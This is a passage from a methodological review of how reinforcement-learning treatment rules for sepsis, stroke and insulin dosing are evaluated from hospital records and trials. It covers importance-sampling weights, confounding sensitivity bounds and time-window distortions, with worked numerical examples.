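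The result also depended on modelling choices. When Komorowski and colleagues kept the learned policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour from 500 groupings of the patients, the learned policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time. The groupings affect the recommendations too. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, researchers learned a sepsis policy with 100 states, then reran the clustering four times from different random starts. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

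### The zero-drug rule

Komorowski and colleagues included two baselines, a policy that picks treatments at random and one that never gives either drug. In most of the 500 versions, the zero-drug policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own care. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that the model or the evaluation was flawed, because withholding both drugs from everyone with sepsis should not save lives.

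Jeter and colleagues argued that importance sampling can give a learned policy a high score for disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases. When doctors treat a very sick patient intensively and the patient dies, the death lowers the doctors' estimated survival but barely affects the estimate for a rule that would have treated the patient differently, because that patient has almost no weight under the rule. Jeter and colleagues also objected to dividing the records into four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one step, so the record may show a vasopressor given to someone with normal blood pressure.

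Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the system on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, using one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to 30% mortality. Yet their version of the policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours.

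Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that the zero-drug estimate was misleading. For that policy, weighted importance sampling discards everyone who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, whereas a policy that favoured healthy patients would mostly have recommended no treatment. They also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

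Komorowski and colleagues' criticisms of the reproduction are strong. Jeter and colleagues used a different model and a small, sicker group of patients, which excluded the decision whether to start a drug. One patient's chart also cannot show how the original system behaves. Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for clinical use.

Their defence of the estimate is weaker. The estimate for a policy that recommends plenty of vasopressors can still depend mostly on a few unusual survivors. A 5% rate of agreement is reassuring for a single decision, but at that rate only one patient in 8,000 would match the policy on three decisions in a row. The reply includes a check in which 2.5 million simulated patients, treated as the doctors would have treated them, had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This supports the model's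 predictions for usual care, for which there is plenty of data, but doesn't test its predictions for the treatments on which the AI Clinician disagreed with doctors.

### How few patients count

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which shares Komorowski and two other authors with the AI Clinician paper, measured how few patients had a nonzero weight. The researchers learned a policy with 750 states from 80% of their sepsis patients and evaluated it on the other 20%, repeating this for 50 random splits. On average, only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. The researchers called 25 the effective sample size, but Kish's formula would give a lower number unless all 25 weights were equal.

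Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for a patient's state, which is as close as a fixed rule can come to usual care, left only 167 patients with nonzero weight.

The estimates varied by method. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted estimator without an outcome model gave never treating anyone a higher value than the doctors' decisions, the learned policy or a random policy. A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but its outcome model made that estimate somewhat too high. A model built from the training data, used alone, put the learned policy's value at about 70. With the study's discount of 5% per step, a 13-step stay that the patient survives is worth about 51, so a value of 70 would require zero mortality and stays of about half the usual length.

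Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, found the same pattern when they rebuilt the AI Clinician on MIMIC-III using its own code. They estimated the doctors' behaviour in several ways, including with neural networks. The results suggested that both the AI Clinician and the zero-drug rule were better than the doctors, with the zero-drug rule appearing best.

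To find out why, Matsson and Johansson used an algorithm to pick ten real patient histories as typical cases and compared the policies on patients similar to each. One typical patient was fairly healthy, and doctors usually gave such patients neither fluids nor a vasopressor. The AI Clinician recommended fluids, so the few who had received them got large weights. For patients similar to two other cases, it recommended a moderate dose of fluids with a low dose of vasopressor. Doctors never gave these patients that combination, so the estimate contained no information about its effect on them.

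They also measured the error in a sepsis simulator, where they knew each policy's true value. On a scale from −1 (everyone dies) to 1 (everyone survives), weighted importance sampling missed the true value by an average of 0.40 when a neural network modelled the doctors' choices. That is an error of 20 percentage points in survival, larger than almost any effect a sepsis researcher would hope to find.

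### Safeguards in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report more checks on their estimates, which make a weak estimate easier to recognise but do not supply the missing evidence.

#### Weight diagnostics

Many researchers now report the effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a learned policy for prescribing antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots, after a stroke. Its estimate covered 44,894 patients but had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, which is below the 10% that the study cites as a common threshold for a reliable estimate. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, although the researchers had trained the policy with conservative Q-learning, a cautious algorithm.

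A study can report a very small effective sample size and still present the improvement as its main result. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' sepsis treatment. Their system samples eight treatments from this model, and a separate model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. On 500 test patients, the doubly robust estimate of the system's value was 0.881, which exceeded the doctors' value by 0.214 (confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Taken literally, this estimate means that about 6% of patients or fewer would die, compared with the 15.2% who did. The effective sample size was 1.9 patients, and a single patient had two thirds of the total weight.

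The interval is much too narrow for so little evidence, partly because the researchers resampled the patients without refitting the models. The method was also unstable. A numerical model that also imitated doctors had a doubly robust value of −0.481, which would mean that about three quarters of patients died. Another policy scored 1.136, although the highest possible value is 1. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not establish a change in mortality.

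Analysts often cap extreme factors to make the estimate less variable. Pei and colleagues limited each factor to between 1/20 and 20, which altered 47% of them. Because of the lower limit, patients whose doctors gave a treatment the rule would almost never choose still contribute to the estimate. A heavily capped estimate therefore partly reflects what doctors did and may differ from the rule's actual value.

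Researchers can also check whether weighting makes the matched patients resemble all patients. At the invented hospital, 20% of untreated patients are severe cases before weighting and 50% afterwards, the same as in the whole hospital. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applies this check to sepsis records and finds that the weights could balance the groups only for the first two time steps. Allowing fewer treatment options improved the balance. According to the study, capping the weights or dividing them by their sum will also make the groups look balanced as the weights become more erratic, so researchers who check balance after either adjustment may miss the problem.

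#### Several estimators

Another safeguard is to estimate a rule's value in two ways and require the estimates to agree. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* allowed a difference of at most 0.02 between a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation. The estimates failed this check with the standard reward, where they differed by 0.055, but passed with a reward adjusted for confounding, where they differed by 0.007.

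If the check fails, at least one estimate is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence that both are right, because they use the same records and the doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation. If few patients carry weight, the correction may be too poor to reveal errors in those predictions. Pei and colleagues also relied on agreement between these two methods, and acknowledge that they share the same predictions.

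#### Rules close to current practice

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* advised researchers to consider only treatments that doctors use and policies similar to the doctors' own. It also suggested policies that offer several acceptable treatments, since more patients would then match the policy. The best-of-eight method partly follows this advice because it chooses only among treatments that the imitation model proposes. But it can make a treatment up to eight times as likely at each decision, and so a sequence of ten treatments up to about a billion times as likely.

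Pei and colleagues set stricter limits when they tested the approach on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital. They blended each policy with the doctors' estimated behaviour until no treatment was more than 20 times as likely under one as under the other, and required an effective sample size of at least a tenth of the patients. Each third of the data held about 190 patients, and for the numerical imitation model the smallest effective sample size in any third was between 97 and 174. But choosing the best of eight treatments no longer clearly helped. The doubly robust estimate rose by 0.010, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.062, and the fitted Q-evaluation estimate fell by 0.024. The stricter limits may not be the only reason for the weaker result, because the Beijing patients were sicker and the policy chose only vasopressor doses there.

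A rule can change survival only where it departs from what doctors already do, as Grolleau and colleagues' formula showed, and the records hold the least information about those decisions. A rule close enough to current practice for a reliable estimate will therefore usually offer only a small gain, and better statistics cannot remove this conflict.

#### Clinicians' judgements

Tang and Wiens propose having clinicians predict the outcomes of treatments that patients did not receive, which adds information from outside the records. A patient could then remain in the estimate after doctors departed from the rule. The method worked well in their simulation, but the simulated predictions were right on average. Real clinicians would have to predict the outcomes of treatments they rarely give, so their predictions may be least reliable where the records contain the fewest cases. If they wrongly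 believe that usual care is best, their predictions will bias the evaluation toward it.

These evaluation methods can fail even without hidden confounders, as they did on EpiCare's randomised episodes. Zhao regards retrospective evaluation as an early stage of testing, in which researchers can identify promising treatment patterns and reject policies that the records cannot support.

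## Errors that a test on past records can miss

Researchers who learn a treatment rule from records usually hold back some patients and estimate the rule's value on them. This exposes a rule that has only picked up chance patterns among its training patients, but it misses errors that affect every record, because the held-back patients had the same doctors and record-keeping.

Suppose the invented hospital had never recorded severity. An analyst splits its 1,000 patients at random into two halves. In the first half, about 67% of treated patients and 82% of untreated patients survived, so the learned rule is "treat none". The second half shows the same pattern. Because reweighting cannot correct for a factor that nobody recorded, the test gives an estimated survival of 82% under the rule, 7.5 points better than current practice. True survival under the rule is 70%, so adopting it would lower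 survival by 4.5 points. Testing the rule on a million patients would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Records from a second hospital would also seem to confirm the estimate if doctors there gave the drug mainly to severe cases too.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Analysts usually know that their records are missing something. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) lists factors its records may not fully capture, including how doctors controlled the source of infection, their choice of antibiotics, their judgement and earlier treatment. The study used conservative Q-learning, a cautious algorithm, but notes that this does not remove the bias caused by how doctors chose whom to treat.

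In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a result. The E-value, which Kalimouttou and colleagues reported for their vasopressin rule, is the best-known example. It comes from a limit on how much a hidden factor can distort a risk ratio. If the factor is at most G times as common in one treatment group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of death by at most D, it can change the risk ratio by a factor of at most

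B = G × D / (G + D − 1)

The E-value is the common value of G and D at which B equals the observed risk ratio r. Solving E²/(2E − 1) = r gives the formula used for the vasopressin rule, E = r + √(r(r − 1)).

At the hospital without severity data, 33% of treated and 18% of untreated patients died, so r is 1.83 and the E-value is 3.07. Severe illness is a stronger factor than that, though an analyst might think it unlikely that such a strong factor had gone unrecorded. It is four times as common among treated patients, and it multiplies the risk of death by five without the drug and by eight with it. With G = 4 and D = 8, the limit B is 2.9, so the true risk ratio could be as low as 1.83/2.9 = 0.63. It is actually 0.75, because the drug reduces deaths from 30% to 22.5%.

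*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives formulas for converting other measures to risk ratios. When at least 15% of patients have the outcome, a hazard ratio HR corresponds roughly to a risk ratio of (1 − 0.5^√HR) / (1 − 0.5^√(1/HR)). The glioblastoma study described earlier had an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.65 for patients whose treatment agreed with the model. This converts to a risk ratio of 0.74 and an E-value of 2.0. Frailty could therefore explain the whole association if the study's adjustments missed it, it was twice as common among patients whose treatment disagreed with the model, and it doubled the risk of death.

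### Bounds on a rule's value

An E-value describes a ratio between two groups of patients. To get a range for V(d) itself, analysts need a model of how far a hidden factor could have influenced doctors' choices. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It assumes that, among patients with the same recorded data x, a hidden factor u can raise or lower the odds of treatment by a factor of at most Λ:

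1/Λ ≤ odds(treatment | x, u) / odds(treatment | x) ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If it is 2, a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient can at most double or halve the odds of treatment.

In the hospital that did record severity, 50 of the 100 untreated severe patients survived. The odds of a severe patient going untreated were 1 to 4, so each of these 100 has a weight of 1 + 4 = 5. If Λ is 2, the correct weight for each patient could be as low as 1 + 4/2 = 3 or as high as 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. The weights must still add up to 500, the number of severe patients. In the worst case, the survivors each have a weight of 3 and the patients who died a weight of 7, so survival without the drug is 150/500 = 30%. In the best case, the weights are swapped and survival is 70%. The same calculation for the other groups gives a range for each rule.

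| Λ | Value of "treat all" | Value of "treat none" | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 70% | 74.5% |
| 1.5 | 74.5% to 79.5% | 62.8% to 77% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% to 80.5% | 59% to 80.5% | 74.5% |

The figure for current practice never changes, because it is the survival rate in the records. "Treat all" is certain to beat it only if Λ is below 1.5. The hidden frailty described in the first section, which would mean that the drug did nothing for severe patients, requires a Λ of 2, because in that scenario the odds of treatment were 8 to 1 for robust patients and 4 to 1 for severe patients as a whole.

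At the hospital that never recorded severity, by contrast, "treat none" seemed to improve survival by 7.5 points, and that false gain disappears only when Λ reaches 1.83. By this measure the false finding is more robust than the true one, which fails at 1.5. Severity changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 4, and an analyst who allowed for that would get a range of 55% to 89% for "treat none". The range contains the true value of 70% but is too wide to guide a decision.

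A sensitivity analysis is therefore only as reliable as the judgement about which values of Λ are plausible. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* bases that judgement on decision-makers' beliefs about the missing factor and describes two ways to inform it. Analysts can measure how much the recorded variables change the odds of treatment and assume that a hidden one changes them no more. They can also compare the bounds with those from an instrument, which is something that influences treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Good instruments are scarce, however. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study from the previous section, tried each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument. It did not rely on the result because patients at hospitals with high and low rates differed significantly on 10 of 28 recorded characteristics.

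#### Hidden factors in a sequence of decisions

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of analysis to patients who need several treatment decisions. Its parameter Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of receiving a treatment can differ between two patients with the same recorded history. In the frailty scenario, the odds were 8 to 1 for robust patients and 2.67 to 1 for frail ones, so Γ is 3.

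Namkoong and colleagues used a toy example to show how quickly bias from a hidden factor can grow. Half of the patients will recover and half will not, whatever the doctors do. At each step, doctors have a 54.5% chance of treating a patient who will recover and a 45.5% chance of treating one who will not, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.44. Patients who will recover are then 1.2 times as common as the others among those treated at one step, and 1.2ⁿ times as common among those treated at all of n steps. An analyst would estimate that always treating leads to recovery in 55% of patients after one decision, 71% after five and 91% after 13, the length of an average sepsis stay in four-hour steps. The true figure is always 50%. More data would not correct this error, and they conclude that such estimates are almost always open to question when a hidden factor can affect every decision.

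Researchers have developed bounds for cases in which an unrecorded factor affects only one treatment decision. One example is whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. An illness missing from the records may influence the doctors' decision, but a trained team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

To find the worst case for a treatment, the analyst predicts how it would have worked for similar patients who received something else. The prediction comes from a regression in which errors count Γ times as much when a patient did worse than predicted. The prediction is the ordinary average when Γ is 1 and moves towards the bad outcomes as Γ rises. Half of the hospital's 100 untreated severe patients survived. With Γ = 3, the regression predicts 1/(1 + 3) = 25% survival without the drug for the 400 severe patients who received it. Averaging this with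 the 50% observed among the untreated, weighted by group size, gives 30%, the same worst case as before. When other decisions follow, the analyst first multiplies each outcome by the usual weights for those decisions.

Namkoong and colleagues tested the bounds on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with up to five decisions per patient. The simulated doctors were more likely to give antibiotics at the start to patients who were going to do well. With a Γ of 2 in the simulation, a standard estimate exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics, but the bounds still showed correctly that giving them was better than withholding them. With a Γ of 5 in the simulation, the bounds supported this conclusion for every assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides each patient's outcome by Γ, supported it only up to 1.75.

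In one version of a simulation of speech therapy for children with autism, giving every child a speech device from the start worked better than beginning with behavioural therapy and adding the device for slow responders. A standard estimate wrongly favoured the second plan. Under the bounds at Γ = 2, hidden confounding could account for that plan's entire apparent advantage.

These results depend on knowing which decision a hidden factor affected. Knowing this is plausible for antibiotics given on arrival, but much less so for vasopressors, which doctors adjust at the bedside for days. The method also needs patients whose later treatment matches the rule, and Namkoong and colleagues found too few such patients beyond about ten decisions.

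*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes later methods for hidden factors that can act at every step. One modifies fitted Q-evaluation so that each round of fitting subtracts the worst effect of a hidden factor of a given strength. Another gives the tightest bounds possible under its assumptions, but it requires the hidden factor to be memoryless, meaning that its value at one step does not carry over to the next, whereas frailty does carry over.

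### An outcome that reflects how ill patients were

An estimate can also go wrong because of the outcome that researchers choose for an algorithm to improve. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* studied the choice of drugs to prevent another stroke, such as antiplatelets, anticoagulants and statins, in 44,894 patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. Each patient had one treatment decision in the acute phase and another at discharge, with six options each time. The main outcome was disability three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), so the study did not test whether a rule would lengthen lives.

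The study tried five families of algorithm and 14 definitions of the reward. It first compared all five families on the same reward, using the registry's earlier and larger set of patients, and none showed a benefit over doctors' choices. The more detailed tests of the reward used only conservative Q-learning. These tests used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate how much the learned policy would gain over the doctors, on a scale where one point of disability corresponds to about 0.17.

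| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus predicted disability | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Same, with the early penalty also corrected | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

A patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. To remove this influence, the study trained a model to predict disability from 743 characteristics that had nothing to do with the treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the outcome. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability. Adding a penalty for patients who worsened within 72 hours had seemed to strengthen the evidence, but after a similar correction to the penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025, or about 0.015 of a point of disability, which chance could easily explain.

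#### What the correction does

A small calculation with the hospital's patients helps to explain both the correction and its cost. Overall, 58% of severe patients and 91% of mild ones survived. Subtract these rates from the survival of each group:

| Severity | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 − 58 = +2 | 50 − 58 = −8 |
| Mild | 95 − 91 = +4 | 90 − 91 = −1 |

An analyst who compares treated with untreated patients and ignores severity finds that the treated do 15 points worse. With the corrected outcomes, the treated average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = +2.4 and the untreated average −2.4, so the treated do 4.8 points better. This estimate has the right sign, but the drug's true average benefit is 7.5 points. The correction removed 36% of the benefit because the analyst subtracted overall survival rates of 58% and 91%, which already include some of the drug's benefit.

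In theory, subtracting a prediction based on patients' initial condition should not change the gap between two policies, because if the evaluation compares equally ill patients, the same number is subtracted from both policies' results. A large change suggests that the evaluation did not fully account for how ill patients were. In the stroke study, the prediction used 743 characteristics and the evaluation model used 421, so some of the extra information may have come from variables that the evaluation lacked.

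The study estimates how much real benefit its correction might hide. In one check, it added known treatment effects to simulated outcomes, and the correction removed 24% to 26% of their size. A formula based on how predictably doctors prescribed statins gives a loss of up to 27%. The same formula gives the 36% loss at the hospital. Allowing for a 27% loss raises the estimated benefit from 0.0033 to 0.0045. The study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.006 or more, so it does not rule out a small benefit. The 24% to 26% and 27% figures come from statins alone, but the policy chose among combinations of several drugs.

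#### Checks that did not reveal the problem

The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an implausibly strong hidden factor could explain it. According to the study, the E-value did not reveal the error because E-values concern factors missing from the records, while stroke severity was in the records and entered the analysis through the outcome.

The E-value calculation is also a poor guide. It divides the gain by its standard error and treats the exponential of the result as a risk ratio. The gain was about 2.2 standard errors, which became a "risk ratio" of 9.4. This ratio depends on how precise the estimate is, so it would grow with more data even if the effect stayed the same. The E-value rose to 36 or 302 under different assumptions about how many of the study's repeated runs were independent.

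The study also compared fitted Q-evaluation with direct Q-values, which are a learning algorithm's own predictions for the treatments it recommends. Over about 450 training runs, the direct Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as the fitted Q-evaluation estimates. Direct Q-values tend to be too high because the algorithm recommends the treatment with the highest estimate. If six treatments were equally good, chance errors would make some estimates too high, and the algorithm would pick one of those treatments. Fitted Q-evaluation reduces this problem by training a separate model for a fixed policy, but its result is also only an estimate.

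#### How far to trust the stroke study

Part of the fall in the three-month comparison may have another cause, because the corrected reward also dropped the original's extra penalty for death and its bonus for recovery with little or no disability. The study's one-year analysis of 35,744 patients avoids this problem because its two rewards differ only in what they subtract. The estimated gain there fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) when the analysis subtracted the average disability of all patients to −0.0004 (p = 0.843) when it subtracted each patient's predicted disability.

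The estimates also depended on the details of the reward. Correcting the three-month outcome but not the early penalty gave an estimated gain of −0.0065, which would mean that the policy was significantly worse than the doctors. Because the evaluation could show a benefit, a harm or no effect depending on such choices, it is weak evidence for any of them.

The study has a single author, Kihun Rhee, who works for JLK, a medical AI company in Seoul. The registry is not public, so other researchers need permission to check the results. Doctors in these hospitals followed guidelines closely, so a learned policy had little room to improve on their decisions. These limitations do not weaken the advice to repeat an evaluation with patients' expected outcomes removed and to look closely at any gain that disappears.

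### Measurements that come after the treatment

Errors can also arise when researchers divide a patient's record into steps, such as the four-hour windows common in sepsis research, and summarise each step as one state and one treatment. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 70 at 8:00 and falls to 52 at 9:00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:15, and the pressure is 68 at 10:00 and 74 at 11:00. The average of the four readings is 66, just above the usual target of 65.

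If the researcher pairs this average with the vasopressor from the same window, the record shows a doctor giving the drug to a patient whose pressure was adequate. The average hides the fall in pressure that prompted the treatment and counts part of the drug's effect as the patient's condition before it. The rule also learns from information that nobody had at 9:15. Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician for a similar problem, since its four-hour steps can show a vasopressor given at normal blood pressure.

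Suppose 200 patients arrive, 100 with low blood pressure and 100 with normal pressure. Doctors give a vasopressor to half of those with low pressure. The drug restores their pressure within the window, and 80% of them survive, compared with 50% of the low-pressure patients who do not get it. Patients with normal pressure never get the drug, and 90% of them survive. The table sorts the same 200 patients by blood pressure at the start of the window and at the end.

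| Blood pressure | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low at the start | 50 patients, 80% survive | 50 patients, 50% survive |
| Normal at the start | None | 100 patients, 90% survive |
| Low at the end | None | 50 patients, 50% survive |
| Normal at the end | 50 patients, 80% survive | 100 patients, 90% survive |

An algorithm that uses the pressure at the start learns to give the drug when the pressure is low, and 85% of patients would survive under that rule. If the algorithm uses the pressure at the end instead, its data include no low-pressure patients who received the drug. Among patients with normal pressure, those on the drug do worse, so the algorithm learns to withhold the drug from everyone. Under that rule 70% would survive, fewer than the 77.5% who survived under the doctors' care.

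The harmful rule would pass a test on held-back patients because their records contain the same mistake. Reweighting gives an estimated survival rate of (50 × 50% + 150 × 90%) / 200 = 80%. The rule seems to save 2.5 more patients per hundred than doctors do, when it actually loses 7.5 more. No variable is missing, and no check on the weights would reveal the problem.

The remedy is to describe the patient using only what was known before the treatment. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) pairs the measurements from one time window with the treatment in the next. A rule trained this way could recommend a treatment at noon using data recorded between 8:00 and noon.

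### Dividing time into equal windows

Correctly pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous window can create a different distortion. In the example, the blood pressure of 52 at 9:00 prompted the treatment at 9:15, but both fall in the same window. The corrected record therefore links the treatment to measurements from 4:00 to 8:00, when the patient was well, and the low reading appears to follow the drug.

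In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for cases in which a high or low glucose reading led a nurse or doctor to change the dose. Half of the responses to high glucose came within 14 minutes. When the researchers divided the records into one-hour windows, the reading and the dose change ended up in the wrong order in more than 70% of cases, and wider windows reversed even more. This is unsurprising, since two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time.

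Averaging can also hide dangerous readings. Glucose readings of 3.0, 8.0, 9.0 and 8.0 mmol/L have a normal average of 7.0, although the first is low enough to need treatment.

#### A simulated trial of resampling

To find out whether these distortions matter, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients in the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, using 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for testing. They modified the simulator to vary the time between insulin decisions at random from 10 minutes to two hours. They used a deliberately suboptimal reinforcement learning program in place of a clinician, and its decisions became the training records.

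They prepared four versions of these records. One was unprocessed and kept the original gaps between decisions, one was divided into 10-minute steps as if each were a separate decision, and two were averaged over two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained three algorithms 50 times each on every version and treated the test patients with the resulting policies. One algorithm only imitated the simulated clinician, while the other two, implicit and conservative Q-learning, were designed to improve on the clinician's decisions. The score depended on how close glucose stayed to the healthy range, with a large penalty if it became dangerously high or low.

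Both improving algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on unprocessed records. Results got worse as the time steps grew longer. Every model trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician whose decisions it had learned from, and some did up to 60% worse than models trained on unprocessed records. Of all the models trained on resampled records, only implicit Q-learning with 10-minute steps outperformed the clinician, and the improvement was modest.

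Ten-minute steps keep events in the right order, but they count a dose that the clinician left unchanged for two hours as 12 separate decisions. The model therefore learns to recommend doses as if they could be corrected every 10 minutes. If nobody returns for two hours, a dose that was supposed to be brief continues. These models also performed worse than expected when they could act every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues think this is because each extra decision adds a chance of error.

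#### Why retrospective evaluation missed the damage

Frost and colleagues then used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate each model's performance from the records, and compared the estimates with the model's results in the simulator. For the two improving algorithms, the estimates were fairly accurate with unprocessed records and with 10-minute steps. With two-hour and four-hour windows, the estimated results were 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the models achieved. Models that seemed much better than the simulated clinician were no better, or worse.

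The researchers attribute this to evaluating the algorithm on records distorted in the same way as the training records. If averaging makes an insulin dose look beneficial, the algorithm learns to recommend it and the evaluator learns to predict a good result. Testing on unseen patients did not help, because the evaluator had learned from windowed training records and the researchers had prepared the test records in the same way.

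Past records may therefore be unable to settle which window length is best. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays for sepsis, using a scale where 100 means every patient survives. On records with four-hour windows, the rules they selected from training with one-, two- and four-hour windows all scored about 94.9 by weighted importance sampling, compared with 94.1 for the doctors, and fitted Q-evaluation gave all three 95.3. On records with one-hour windows, effective sample sizes were only 26 to 50, from a test set of about 2,750 stays. Sun and Tang concluded that one- and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall, but all their estimates came from windowed records. In Frost and colleagues' simulator, where the models treated simulated patients directly, the differences between windows were large.

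Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times between decisions. In fitted Q-evaluation this requires only a small change to the target, from r + γQ(s′, d(s′)) to

r + γ^Δ Q(s′, d(s′))

where Δ is the time until the next decision and r is the total reward collected in between, discounted in the same way. The approach is rare. Of the 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that they reviewed, 43 had resampled their data, and only one modelled irregular gaps between decisions. Forty-five relied entirely on past records for their evaluation.

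The loss may be larger or smaller in hospitals than it was in the simulated trial. The virtual patients had only a few measurements, so averaging may have removed a larger share of the useful information than it would in intensive care. The gaps between decisions were also random, whereas real clinicians return sooner when a patient gets worse. The score measured glucose control over 48 hours, and a sepsis rule that aims to prevent deaths could be more or less sensitive to the same distortions.

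## Testing a rule on completed randomised trials

Hospital records are misleading mainly because doctors had reasons for the treatments they chose. In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, and follow-up starts when the treatment is assigned. Researchers can test a learned rule on a completed trial by applying it to each participant's measurements from before randomisation. They estimate survival under the rule from the participants whose assigned treatment matched its recommendation.

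The analyst still weights each matched patient by one divided by the probability of a match, but the trial's design fixes that probability, so there is no need to model doctors' behaviour. If a trial gave a drug to two thirds of its patients, the weight is 1.5 for a matched patient whom the rule would treat and 3 for one whom it would not. These weights are right even if nobody recorded frailty, because frailty did not influence who was assigned the drug. In a trial of 1,000 patients with even odds, about 500 match any rule. They all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is also about 500, compared with 200 for "treat only mild" in the invented hospital's records.

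Testing a rule on trial data still requires some assumptions, because patients can drop out and a hospital may deliver a treatment differently than the trial did. Trial datasets can also include patients who chose their own treatment, as DeepSurv's German breast cancer data did.

### The gain over treating everyone

For the patients whom a rule would treat, following the rule and treating everyone come to the same thing. The two differ only for the patients whom the rule would leave untreated, each of whom gains Y(0) − Y(1) from being spared:

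V(d) − V(all) = E[{1 − d(X)} × {Y(0) − Y(1)}] = P(d(X) = 0) × E[Y(0) − Y(1) | d(X) = 0]

A rule's survival gain over treating everyone is the share of patients it leaves untreated, multiplied by their average gain from not being treated. If a rule leaves 20% of patients untreated and their survival is 5 percentage points higher without the drug, survival in the whole population rises by 1 percentage point. The rule's gain over treating no one is the share of patients it treats, multiplied by their average gain from treatment.

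To estimate the gain over "treat all", the analyst compares the trial's two arms among the patients whom the rule would spare. The other patients don't affect the estimate. In a 1,000-patient trial with 1:1 randomisation, a rule that spares 20% leaves about 100 patients in each arm. If 75% of the untreated and 70% of the treated survive, the difference is 5 points, with a standard error of about 6. Averaged over all patients, the gain is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3, so the trial could not distinguish the rule from treating everyone. Rules that treat nearly everyone are the hardest to test. The vasopressin rule from the OVISS study, for example, left only 13% of patients without the drug.

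The formula also implies that a rule can beat "treat all" on survival only if the treatment shortens some patients' lives and the rule can identify enough of them.

### Measures of how well a rule selects patients

Statisticians have developed several other measures for randomised data. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, propose the population average prescriptive effect, or PAPE, which is the value of a rule minus the value of treating the same share of patients at random. If the rule treats a share p of patients, and the average treatment effect is τ₁ among those it treats and τ₀ among those it spares, then

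PAPE = p(1 − p)(τ₁ − τ₀)

For "treat only severe" at the hospital, the PAPE is 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 1.25 points. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so rules that treat about half of the patients can differ most from random selection, as *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) finds. Imai and Li estimate the PAPE from trial data without modelling the outcome. The PAPE suits cases where a treatment is scarce and a hospital has to choose who gets it. Imai and Li also average it over a range of budgets (limits on the share of patients treated) to get a single score for a model.

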